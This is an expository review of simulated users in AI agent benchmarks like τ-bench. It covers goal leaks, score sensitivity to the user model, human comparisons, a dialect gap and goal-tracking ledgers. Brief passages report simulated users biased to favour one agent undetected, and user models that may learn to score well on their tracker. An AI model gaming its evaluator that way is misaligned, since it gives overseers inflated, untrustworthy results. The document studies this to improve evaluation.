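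Simulated users leak their hidden goals in three main ways. They may put every detail in their first message, and they tend to give complete information earlier than people do. They may mention a fallback, or the highest price they would accept, before the agent gives them a reason to. Or they may repeat the wording of their instructions, which sometimes include the answer the agent is meant to find.

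### Mei Davis says too much

Suppose that the instructions for Mei Davis, who can have either her return or her exchange but not both, also tell her to give details only as they become relevant. A conversation without leaks might then go like this:

1. Mei asks to return the water bottle and to exchange the pet bed and the office chair for the cheapest versions.
2. The agent asks who she is, and she gives her name and postcode.
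3. The agent reads her order, sees from the policy that it can do only one of these things, and asks which she prefers.
4. Mei wants whichever saves her more money, and asks for both amounts.
5. The agent works out and reports both amounts, and makes the return once she has agreed to it.

Now suppose Mei's first message includes her name and postcode, both requests, her preference for the larger saving and her wish to know both amounts. The agent no longer needs to ask the questions in steps 2 and 3, so an agent that never asks customers for anything except the final yes can pass.

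Or suppose she holds back at first, but when she gives her name and postcode, she adds that if she can do only one of the two things, she wants the one that saves more. Nobody has told her that there is a limit, so the agent can infer from her remark that there might be one before finding it in the policy. A careless agent that was about to start with the exchange, which would have ruled out the return, now has a reason to stop and compare the two. The same thing happens in a negotiation if a buyer mentions the most it would pay before the seller names a price.

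A simulated user can also leak information less obviously, by copying the wording of its instructions. The task writer used "pet bed" and "cheapest version" because those terms fit the shop's catalogue. A customer using her own words might ask for "something less pricey for the dog", and the agent would have to work out which item she meant. The leak is worse if the instructions contain the answer. A less careful writer might have stated in Mei's instructions that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. If Mei repeated those figures, the agent could send them back to her without opening the catalogue.

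In each of these conversations, the shop refunds the bottle to the right card and the agent's messages contain both amounts, so the reward is 1 regardless of where the agent got its information.

A leak is therefore the opposite of a task-critical error. It inflates pass@k the most, whereas task-critical errors do the most harm to pass^k. Suppose an agent can complete a task only when the user leaks, which happens at random in one conversation in ten. Its success rate, pass^4 and pass@4 should all be 0, but they are 0.1, 0.0001 and about 0.34. If the model playing the user leaks the same detail in nearly every run, pass^k is inflated too, because the agent passes nearly every time.

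Leaks also help some agents more than others. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on deliberately vague requests for database queries, which they had to clarify with a simulated user. In the version with a fixed conversational protocol, GPT-5 completed 14.5% of the opening sub-tasks, the lowest of seven models. Its success rate rose significantly when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained. GPT-5 could evidently write the queries but was poor at asking clarifying questions. A simulated user that volunteered the same clarifications would have hidden that weakness.

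### What the user cannot give away

A simulated user can leak only what it knows. Mei's instructions don't contain the order number, the item number, her credit card's identifier or the two amounts, all of which are in the answer key. Even if she recited all of her instructions, the agent would still have to find the order, apply the policy and do the subtraction.

Such leaks leave much of the test intact. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by GPT-4o on the shop's tasks and attributed 55% to wrong arguments in tool calls or wrong information given to the customer. These errors happened largely because the agent reasoned badly about the database, and a more talkative customer would have prevented few of them. Another 25% of the failures came from wrong decisions about the shop's rules, and a leak could have helped more with these. For example, if Yusuf Rossi had described both of his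 exchanges in full at the start, the agent might have put them in a single call.

Removing exact identifiers from the simulated user's instructions can reduce the risk further. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) generates training conversations by first sampling precise requirements, such as cancelling a particular order, and then blurring them. The order is described by a few of its items, the customer's account by an email address or a name and postcode, and the payment method as "credit card", sometimes with the brand or the last four digits. The simulated user sees only these blurred requirements, while the checking program uses the originals. Chen and colleagues verify that each description fits only one thing, so the outcome stays unique. They argue that exact identifiers would turn the task into trivial slot-filling.

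### Users who know the answer

In some designs, the simulated user knows the answer. The clearest cases come from conversational recommendation, where a system asks about someone's tastes and then suggests something such as a film or restaurant. Developers often test these systems with a simulated user who has one item in mind. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) builds the user's profile from a favourable review of the chosen item, a summary of its other favourable reviews and its main attributes. In *Re2A* (2026), the user knows the target item and accepts a recommendation only if it matches. The only safeguard against a leak is an instruction to keep the item private.

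This safeguard proved weak. In *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) analysed iEvaLM, a well-known evaluation method of this kind, on two widely used datasets. They found that both the simulated user's replies and the earlier conversation given to the recommender sometimes leaked the title. A recommender that finds the title in either place can succeed by repeating it.

A simulated user can also spoil the test without naming the item. According to *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024), giving users a predetermined target turns the conversation into a guessing game, when it should test how well the system draws out preferences. One solution is to remove the target. In *Interplay*, Ramos, Xia and colleagues (2026) train one model as the user and another as the recommender, and neither has access to a predetermined item. Neither model can then leak the answer, but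 a program also has no recorded answer to check the result against.

*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) lists leakage among three critical challenges and defines it as items from the simulated user's profile appearing word for word in the messages. A program can easily count such cases, but it would miss a user who asked for "that film about the ship and the iceberg" instead of naming it.

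Database queries pose a similar problem. If a request mentions "urgent care" without defining it, the simulated user has to explain the term based on the correct query, and could reveal the query itself. To measure this problem, Huo and colleagues collected 2,100 questions that an agent might ask, and experts labelled how the user should respond to each. The user should refuse some of them, such as attempts to obtain the answer itself. Ordinary simulated users failed on up to 67.4% of these, depending on the model.

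Their alternative works in two stages. A language model first sorts the agent's question into one of three types: a question about an ambiguity that the author has annotated, another reasonable question about the query, or a question to refuse. The simulator then writes a reply that fits the type. This cut the failure rate to as little as 2.7%, but leaks remain possible because the second stage still draws on the correct query.

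These are failure rates for improper questions, so they don't show how often leaks occur in ordinary conversations. An agent that never tries to get the answer out of the user would benefit much less from leaks. Huo and colleagues also had human experts play the user on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their rates under the two-stage user and at 0.61 with their rates under an ordinary simulated user. GPT-4o played both simulated users. The higher correlation is encouraging, but with only seven models the difference could easily be due to chance.

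Sometimes designers share part of the answer for a good reason. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, found that a user who knew only its goal couldn't always tell whether the agent had finished the task, or answer follow-up questions, and so made things up. They added a "knowledge boundary", which lists what the user knows and doesn't know and includes part of the expected result. They then added example dialogues, and checked 1,032 conversations by hand, with GPT-4o in both roles:

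| Contents of the user's instructions | Invented information | Failure to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| Goal, knowledge boundary and examples | 6.97% | 0.77% |

Telling the simulated user what it doesn't know clearly helps. But the agent should not hear the expected result from the user, and these two categories don't count leaks separately. Some of the reduction in invented information may have come with more leaks.

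### Detecting leaks

The end-state check still passes when a simulated user leaks its goal, so finding a leak requires reading the conversation. *SEATauBench* counts leaks only together with other errors. The audit in *One Success Isn't Reliability* covers 19,390 messages from simulated users, but checks only for unsupported claims and contradictions. A simulated user that recited every fact at the first opportunity would pass the audit, because every fact would be true.

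An experiment can detect simulated users who reveal everything in their first message. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, removes the user after that message and runs the tasks again. Performance falls significantly across models, so the first messages evidently don't contain everything the agents need. The experiment can't detect a user who withholds information at first but later reveals more than the agent asked for.

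A record of each disclosure is more useful for that. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps one for every conversation. If a user begins with "I want to fly to Sydney", the record marks the destination as known and the departure city and date as unknown. If the agent then fills in a departure city the user hasn't mentioned, the program labels this a hallucination. The labels agree with human evaluation 89% of the time. The record is meant to catch agents that guess, but it could also catch users that leak, by showing which facts became known before the agent asked for them.

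### Rules about what to reveal

Designers can also limit leaks with rules about when the user may reveal each fact. Three recent systems differ mainly in how much information the agent has to ask for. Thinkingbox is the environment for the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, and STT-Arena is Hui and colleagues' benchmark with changing environments.

| | First message | Further details | Facts the user doesn't have |
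|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox | Fixed text | Only what the agent asks for | Asks about the missing items or replies "I don't know" |
| STT-Arena | Fixed request | Only when the agent asks directly | Adds nothing beyond the request and the user's profile |
| CoVe | A vague or partial request, which the model writes | Gradually, until the user has stated everything | Describes the same thing in another way |

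A fixed first message prevents the simulated user from revealing everything at the start. In one Thinkingbox task, the simulated user plays Taylor Brooks, who wants to upgrade a shop membership. Its instructions contain a name, an email address and the reason for the upgrade, which it may provide when the agent asks for more information.

CoVe's user eventually states all its requirements even if the agent never asks for them, so it is a weaker test of whether an agent asks good questions. But it suits generating training data, because a requirement that never comes up would waste the conversation.

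The strictest rules leave little to the judgement of the model playing the user. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), each hidden fact has trigger keywords, and the user releases the fact only if the agent's question matches those keywords in meaning. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) restricts what the simulated user knows and, in tasks where the agent may request more information, fixes the replies in advance.

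Strict rules about when a user reveals facts can also make a task unsolvable by withholding one that the agent needs. Suppose a simulated diner wants a restaurant near University Avenue but is set to say so only when asked about the area. If the agent asks "How far are you willing to travel?", which is a reasonable question, the user may not count it as a match and may withhold the location, leaving the agent unable to complete the task. Designers who withhold facts on purpose to make a user more difficult run the same risk.

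Strict rules are harder for the agent to work under when the number of messages is limited. Thinkingbox allows the simulated user ten follow-up messages. An agent that asks for one detail at a time may run out, but it can ask for several at once. Huo and colleagues instead adjust the limit to the task in their conversational setting. The agent may ask one question for each annotated ambiguity, plus three more by default, so it always has enough questions to ask about each one. The average task in the full benchmark has about four ambiguities, which allows about seven questions.

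Rules against leaks can also conflict with rules against inventing details. Thinkingbox requires the simulated user to copy names, dates and numbers exactly from its instructions or the conversation, whereas recommendation researchers treat exact copying of items as a leak. Copying is right for an email address, which the agent needs letter for letter, but less suitable for a product description, because the agent should have to work out what the customer means.

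Thinkingbox also tells the user not to add preferences unless the agent explicitly asks for them. Under that rule, Mei might agree to an exchange without mentioning that she wants to save as much as possible. The test would still be fair, because the agent could have asked. People do reveal their wishes bit by bit, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) points out, but many real customers would mention a wish like this without being asked.

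CoVe's rule for missing facts avoids one of these dead ends. If Sophia Silva could only answer "I don't know" when asked for her flight number, an agent might give up. Under CoVe's rule, she would say she doesn't remember the number and describe the flight she took on 10 May.

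## How far do scores depend on who plays the user?

Task-critical errors by the simulated user put a ceiling on the score of even a perfect agent. Barres and colleagues found them in 12% of shop conversations. Suppose they strike independently, at the same rate e in every task. A perfect agent then passes one attempt with probability 1 − e, and its score over k attempts is

pass^k = (1 − e)<sup>k</sup>.

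At 12%, the ceiling is 0.88 for one attempt, 0.60 for four and 0.36 for eight. But the result depends on how the errors are spread over the tasks, even if their average rate stays the same:

| Where the errors fall | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of attempts at every task | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 24% of attempts at half the tasks, none at the rest | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Every attempt at the same 12% of tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

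In the last row, the user spoils the same tasks on every attempt, so further attempts don't spoil any more. Real benchmarks probably fall between the first and last rows. Where they fall depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Yao and colleagues ran the user at temperature 1.0, so its mistakes can vary between attempts. Barres and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for both the user and the agent, so a user that goes wrong on one attempt is more likely to go wrong again on the same task.

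A steep fall from pass^1 to pass^8 is therefore weak evidence that an agent is erratic. A perfectly consistent agent might complete the same 69% of tasks whenever the user makes no mistake, and never complete the rest. If user errors independently spoiled 12% of its attempts, it would score about 61% on pass^1 and 25% on pass^8, which are roughly GPT-4o's 2024 figures for the shop.

User errors probably don't explain all of GPT-4o's decline. Yao and colleagues read 40 of its failed conversations and blamed the agent for 36 and faulty instructions for 4. But they judged the agent strictly. In one of the 36, the customer accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features against the instructions.

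The ceiling is also uncertain. The 12% comes from 6 of 50 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 24%. If errors are independent, the ceiling for eight attempts could be anywhere from about 0.7 down to 0.1. Shi and colleagues found 4 such conversations in 194 in the newer simulated bank, which would put the ceiling there at about 0.85.

### One agent, several users

If the user's errors lower the score, changing the model that plays the user should change the score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with a second copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

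The nine-point gap between the highest and lowest scores may reflect who played the customer, but the runs with each of those two customers had a standard deviation of more than three points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the public tasks in training, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the effect of this from that of its greater ability.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found a larger effect. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven user models on 375 tasks, once each. These are the agent's success rates in percent:

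| Model playing the user | Airline | Shop | Telecom | Bank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.0 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 45.4 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 45.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.0 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 44.3 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-31B | 84.0 | 76.3 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-26B | 88.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 43.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 71.9 | 94.7 | 41.2 | 72.0 |
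| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0 | 58.8 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 64.4 |

In the shop, the same agent completed from 67 (58.8%) to 101 (88.6%) of 114 tasks depending on which model played the customer, a spread that chance can't plausibly explain. The lowest score came with GPT-5.4-mini, but even without it the scores range from 71.9% to 88.6%. A ten-point gap between two agents on a shop leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one is better if their developers used different models as the customer. In the bank, the differences are small enough to be chance.

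Jain and Sandhu also had a language model check whether each user followed its instructions. When the user strayed from its goal, for example by stopping early or accepting a forbidden outcome, the agent's pass rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average. When the user gave information too soon, the most common fault, the rate was only about 4 points lower, and in many combinations of model and domain it was higher. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the user broke its instructions in some way.

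An agent can score the same with simulated customers that differ widely in how often they follow their instructions. In telecom, the agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of user model. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and consult a user, reports standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points across user models on its two measures, again with GPT-5.5 as the agent. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which studies how much human participation helps agents, GPT-4.1's success rate ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% over four user models, a difference of only 8 tasks out of 60. The agent succeeded on about 15% of tasks without a user, so the benchmark's main conclusion, that participation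 helps, held with all four.

Agents may also keep the same ranking when a change of simulated user changes their scores. *OmniaBench* (2026) tested three agents with three user models and got the same ranking each time, while the scores varied by about 7% of their average. However, three agents is a small sample, and agents with very different scores will keep their order with almost any user.

A ranking is more likely to be wrong if the simulated user treats the agents differently. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and three existing methods of assessing simulated users did not detect the favouritism. The tasks involved web apps, games and other products that the user inspects and approves.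 Checking the end state in a shop task leaves less room for favouritism, because a wrong refund fails the check even if the simulated customer accepts it.

Changing the simulated user can also have effects that the average score doesn't show. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) had the τ-bench customer write in Chinese instead of English. Overall success didn't clearly change, but the rate of breakdowns in one agent's runs changed by a factor of two to ten.

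### People in the customer's place

These results don't show which simulated user is most like a real one. To find out, Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer, with GPT-4o still as the agent. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o in both roles and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They then picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all.

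The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each read the instructions for four tasks, two harder and two easier, and typed messages to the agent until they considered the conversation finished. The researchers had removed names and personality traits from the instructions. For example, Yusuf Rossi became "User b63", was no longer described as detail-oriented, and had to start the conversation by giving his email address.

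The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants. With the simulated user, its success rates at the six difficulty levels ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. The overall difference is only about five points because the simulated rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

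Seshadri and colleagues summarise these gaps as a calibration error,

ECE = Σ w<sub>i</sub> |h<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>|,

where h<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> are the success rates with human and simulated users at level i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the share of human conversations at that level. The result for American participants was 15.1 percentage points. Zero would mean that the simulated user predicted the human result at every level.

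Part of this error probably comes from using only five runs to measure each task's difficulty, rather than from differences between people and the simulated user. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that had failed all five runs would succeed about 14% of the time in further runs with the same simulated user, and tasks that had passed all five would succeed about 86% of the time. Comparing the simulated user with itself in this way would give a calibration error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1.

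The same effect may explain another result. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level of difficulty. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt. But under the same assumption about true success rates, about 11 would have moved in a rerun with no changes.

The gap at the 60% level is harder to dismiss, because rerunning would account for only about 3 of its 21 points. But it is based on three tasks, so one or two unusual tasks could have caused it.

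People also failed in different ways. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault:

| Customer | Agent at fault | Customer at fault | Both at fault | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Human | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

If these samples are representative, mistakes by the user alone ruined about a fifth of all the simulated conversations and about a third of the human ones. People are harder for agents to serve partly because they misread their instructions or only half follow them. A score from tests with people is therefore a better guide to how an agent would do in real use, but it is less fair to the agent because more of the failures are not its fault.

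### Equal service to different groups

"Fair" has a second meaning, which is that an agent serves different groups of people equally well. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by comparing white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second:

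| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

Most of these groups had about 40 participants, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22, so the largest gap is also the least certain. The overall gap remained significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers controlled for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty.

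The study doesn't establish that dialect is the cause, because the two groups also differ in race and anything associated with it. The conversations looked similar on the surface, with both groups writing 12 to 13 words per turn and being polite in about 19% of turns. The clearest difference is in the agent's tool calls. The agent made the right call with a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. It may have misunderstood these speakers more often, or they may have given different details.

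A standard benchmark would not reveal such a gap, because it uses one kind of simulated customer and produces one score. This customer also predicted results better for speakers of Standard American English (a calibration error of 11.7 points) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points). So even a benchmark that scores the agent fairly may not show whether the agent treats people equally.

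The differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations with Indians, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, which were not significant differences. Seshadri and colleagues also gave the simulated user a name and a city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Since the simulated users showed no obvious speech traits from any of these countries, much of this variation may again be noise from a small number of runs.

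### 451 people and 31 models

The broadest comparison with people is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, and compared their behaviour on four dimensions:

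| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, variety | GPT-4o is polite in 49.0% of turns, people in 15.3% |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gives 4.8 identifiers per turn, people 2.6 |
| Clarification | Doubts and questions | GPT-4o sounds unsure in 14.6% of turns, people in 7.3% |
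| Reaction to errors | Frustration, blame, changes of plan | GPT-4o changes its approach in 19.1% of turns, people in 8.4% |

For each measure, with value m for the model and h for people, the similarity score is

100 × 2 min(m, h) / (m + h).

Equal values give a score of 100, and the figures for politeness give about 48. The User-Sim Index averages the four dimension scores with two other numbers, one based on the calibration error and the other on how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

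The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared groups of people with one another, they got 92.7. The exact scores may be off, because the paper prints two tables with different calibration errors (GPT-4o has 0.206 in one and 0.096 in the other), but DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same top score in both, well below the human figure. A more capable model isn't necessarily more lifelike, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scores well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

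One of the clearest differences between human and simulated users is how soon they give complete information. In one shop task, the user plays Daiki Johnson, who wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name, a postcode and if possible the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o in the same role gave its name and postcode in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The human needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

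GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the user than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated users give the agent an "easy mode" because they reveal everything early, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never show impatience.

The gap is real, but early disclosure may not be the main reason for it. Jain and Sandhu found that early disclosure barely affects whether a strong agent passes. Mistakes by people playing the customer are a likelier cause, since Seshadri and colleagues often blamed the human user for failures. But carelessness can't explain the whole gap, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the worst role-playing by keeping only conversations that a GPT-5 judge had approved.

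The index measures how closely a simulated user resembles people, not how well it keeps to its goal. A simulated customer that followed every instruction would still lose points for writing in polite, complete sentences.

Making a simulated user more lifelike is also difficult. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%. But the share of unsure turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

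### Does the customer agree with the end-state check?

After each conversation, the participants in this study rated the agent and reported whether it had completed the task. Their reports of success were only weakly associated with the end-state reward (Cramér's V was 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

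People were slightly more satisfied with the failures (70.6%) than with the passes (67%), unless the two percentages count partial successes differently. The reward can still be useful, because the program checks the database, which participants couldn't see. If the agent sent a refund to the wrong card and reported that all was well, they had no reason to doubt it.

In other cases the customer's judgement is better, as when the agent solves the problem in a way that the task's author overlooked and the participant calls it a success. Correct refusals add to the disagreement, because a customer who is denied something the policy forbids may reasonably answer that the task failed. The survey had a separate "No" answer for cases where the agent clearly explained a policy reason. Of the conversations with that answer, 81% had a reward of 1, so most of these refusals matched the answer key. The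 reward alone doesn't show whether an agent completed a task or correctly refused it.

Replacing the end-state check with the simulated user's opinion would be a mistake. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much higher than people did on how human the agent seemed and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether the agent had completed the task.

### Role-players and flawed tasks

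Participants in both human studies were playing a role, so someone paid to return Daiki Johnson's air purifier loses nothing if the refund fails. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* points out that a τ-bench customer can't decide against returning an item either, because its instructions fix that goal in advance. Real customers change their minds. The role-players are therefore a good standard for how people word their messages and misread instructions, but a poor one for what people do when their own money is at stake.

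Both studies also used the original τ-bench tasks, with their faulty answer keys and vague instructions. Since people and models faced the same tasks, a wrong key should lower both scores, but vague instructions may not affect them equally. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that refining the instructions in trial runs with language models may have introduced a bias. If an instruction doesn't specify which credit card to use, a model may usually pick the one in the key, while people pick either. That would make simulated users look easier to serve than they are, and neither study measured how much of the gap this explains.

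The differences between models and people also appear outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones in coding and writing and found a large gap.

The two τ-bench studies each paired participants with a single agent, GPT-4o in one and GPT-5.2 in the other, so they can show whether an agent's score changes when people replace simulated users, but not whether the ranking of agents changes. The closest evidence on rankings comes from Huo and colleagues' study of database queries, where seven models' scores with human experts tracked their scores with a carefully constrained simulated user fairly well. For τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose using simulated users to compare many agents first, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether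 the ranking stays the same.

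## What keeps a simulated user on its goal?

The model playing the customer usually receives its goal once and must work out from the transcript how much of it is done. To keep the model on its goal, developers have tried tracking its progress for it, training models specially for the customer role, giving the customer a simulated device to report on, and checking what the model writes.

### A ledger of the goal

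Mehri and colleagues keep the record outside the conversation, in a method they call user goal state tracking. GPT-4o first splits the goal into separate items and sorts them into the five kinds: profile, policy, task objective, requirement and preference. After every turn, meaning one user message and the agent's answer, a second model (Qwen2.5-72B) goes through the items one by one and updates their status. The rules depend on the kind of item:

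- Profile and policy items start as "aligned", and a single breach makes them "misaligned" for good.
- Preferences start as "misaligned" and become "aligned" once the user has expressed them.
- Task objectives and requirements start as "incomplete" and can move to "attempted" and then to "complete".

Take Mei Davis again, and suppose that the agent has already identified her and the rest takes three turns:

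1. Mei asks to return the bottle and to exchange the bed and chair for the cheapest versions. The agent explains that it can do only one of these and asks which.
2. Mei wants whichever saves her more, and asks for both amounts. The agent reports them and asks her to confirm the return.
3. Mei says yes, and the agent makes the return.

| Item | Kind | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
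| In debt and sad | Profile | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Very brief messages | Policy | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Return the bottle | Task | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Exchange the bed and chair | Task | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Attempted |
| Cheapest versions | Requirement | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Attempted |
| Learn both savings | Requirement | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
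| Take the larger saving | Preference | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |

The simulated user sees the latest ledger before it writes. In symbols, its next message changes from U(C<sub>i−1</sub>) to

u<sub>i</sub> = U(C<sub>i−1</sub>, S<sub>i−1</sub>),

where S<sub>i−1</sub> is the ledger after the previous turn. When the agent asks Mei to choose, the ledger lists her preference as still unexpressed, so a model that had lost track of it gets it back when it matters.

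The exchange never happens. If the only statuses were "complete" and "incomplete", the tracker would have to count that against Mei, even though she asked for the exchange and the shop's rule prevented it. "Attempted" means the user tried hard enough but was stopped by something outside its control, and Mehri and colleagues count it as a success for the user. The return is also marked "attempted" if the agent wrongly refuses it. The episode then earns 0, but the failure isn't counted against the user. If Mei hung up without mentioning the exchange, the item would stay "incomplete" and would count against her.

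Keeping the simulated user on its goal matters more once the ledger supplies a training reward. A user model that lost reward whenever the agent failed would learn to prevent those failures, for instance by giving the agent more help than a customer should.

The rules have weaknesses. The tracker has to judge how much trying is enough, so a user that asks once and gives up may still pass. The rule for preferences can also encourage leaks. If the shop has the keyboard that Yusuf Rossi wants, he has no reason to mention that he would accept one without a backlight. But read literally, the rule marks that fallback as "misaligned" in the ledger until he mentions it.

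### Reminders, fine-tuning and rewards

Mehri and colleagues used the ledger in three stages. First, they showed it to the user model at every turn. Then they had Llama-3.3-70B play the user in 1,000 conversations with the ledger in view, reasoning about its progress before each reply, and fine-tuned two small models on the results. The small models learned to reason this way themselves, so they no longer needed the ledger. Finally, they applied group-relative training, rewarding each reply by how many of five conditions it met, one for each kind of ledger item.

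These are the average success rates, in percent, over the five kinds of item. The MultiWOZ goals are a harder set that Mehri and colleagues wrote for this evaluation.

| User model | Goals | Plain | Ledger shown | Fine-tuned | Group-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Airline | 81.8 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shop | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiWOZ | 72.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 | 80.0 |
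| Qwen2.5-7B | Airline | 82.7 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shop | 82.0 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiWOZ | 61.3 | 63.7 | 72.3 | 75.4 |

The largest gains over the plain user were 5.4 points from showing the ledger, 11.0 from fine-tuning and 14.1 from group-relative training. The typical gain was smaller. Across all five models tested, showing the ledger raised the score in 11 of 15 combinations of model and goal set, but the average gain over all 15 was little more than one point, and Gemma-3-27B's score on MultiWOZ fell by nine points. Training helped least on the shop's goals, although they made up half of the training goals. It helped more on the airline's goals, which were not used in training.

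Mehri and colleagues also tried repeating the bare goal at every turn, without any record of progress. The full ledger did better in 10 of the 15 combinations, but two large losses on MultiWOZ made the two methods about equal on average. This is weaker support for tracking progress than Teja and colleagues found in their booking workflows, where repeating the goal hurt and a running record of attempts helped a great deal.

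Average scores can also hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on another. After group-relative training, Llama-3.1-8B completed or attempted 99.7% of its MultiWOZ tasks, up from 86.1%, but its success on profile items, which describe the person it was simulating, fell from 73.6% to 59.0%.

The tracker is itself a language model, so Mehri and colleagues checked it against ten graduate students, who filled in the ledger by hand for 30 conversations. The students and the tracker agreed on 85.7% of the statuses. Agreement was lowest for policy items, at 72.7%, and simulated users also do worst on these items. Plain users kept to only 37% to 66% of their policies in the airline and shop tasks. A policy item can't recover from a breach, so a tracker that wrongly reported a breach in 3% of turns would fault about a quarter of flawless ten-turn conversations.

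The method also requires many model calls, because it judges each item separately after each turn. Mei's seven items and three turns take 21 calls to a 72-billion-parameter model, and a ten-turn conversation would take 70. Fine-tuned users don't need these calls when they play the customer, but their training reward and final scores both come from the tracker. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to score well on the tracker.

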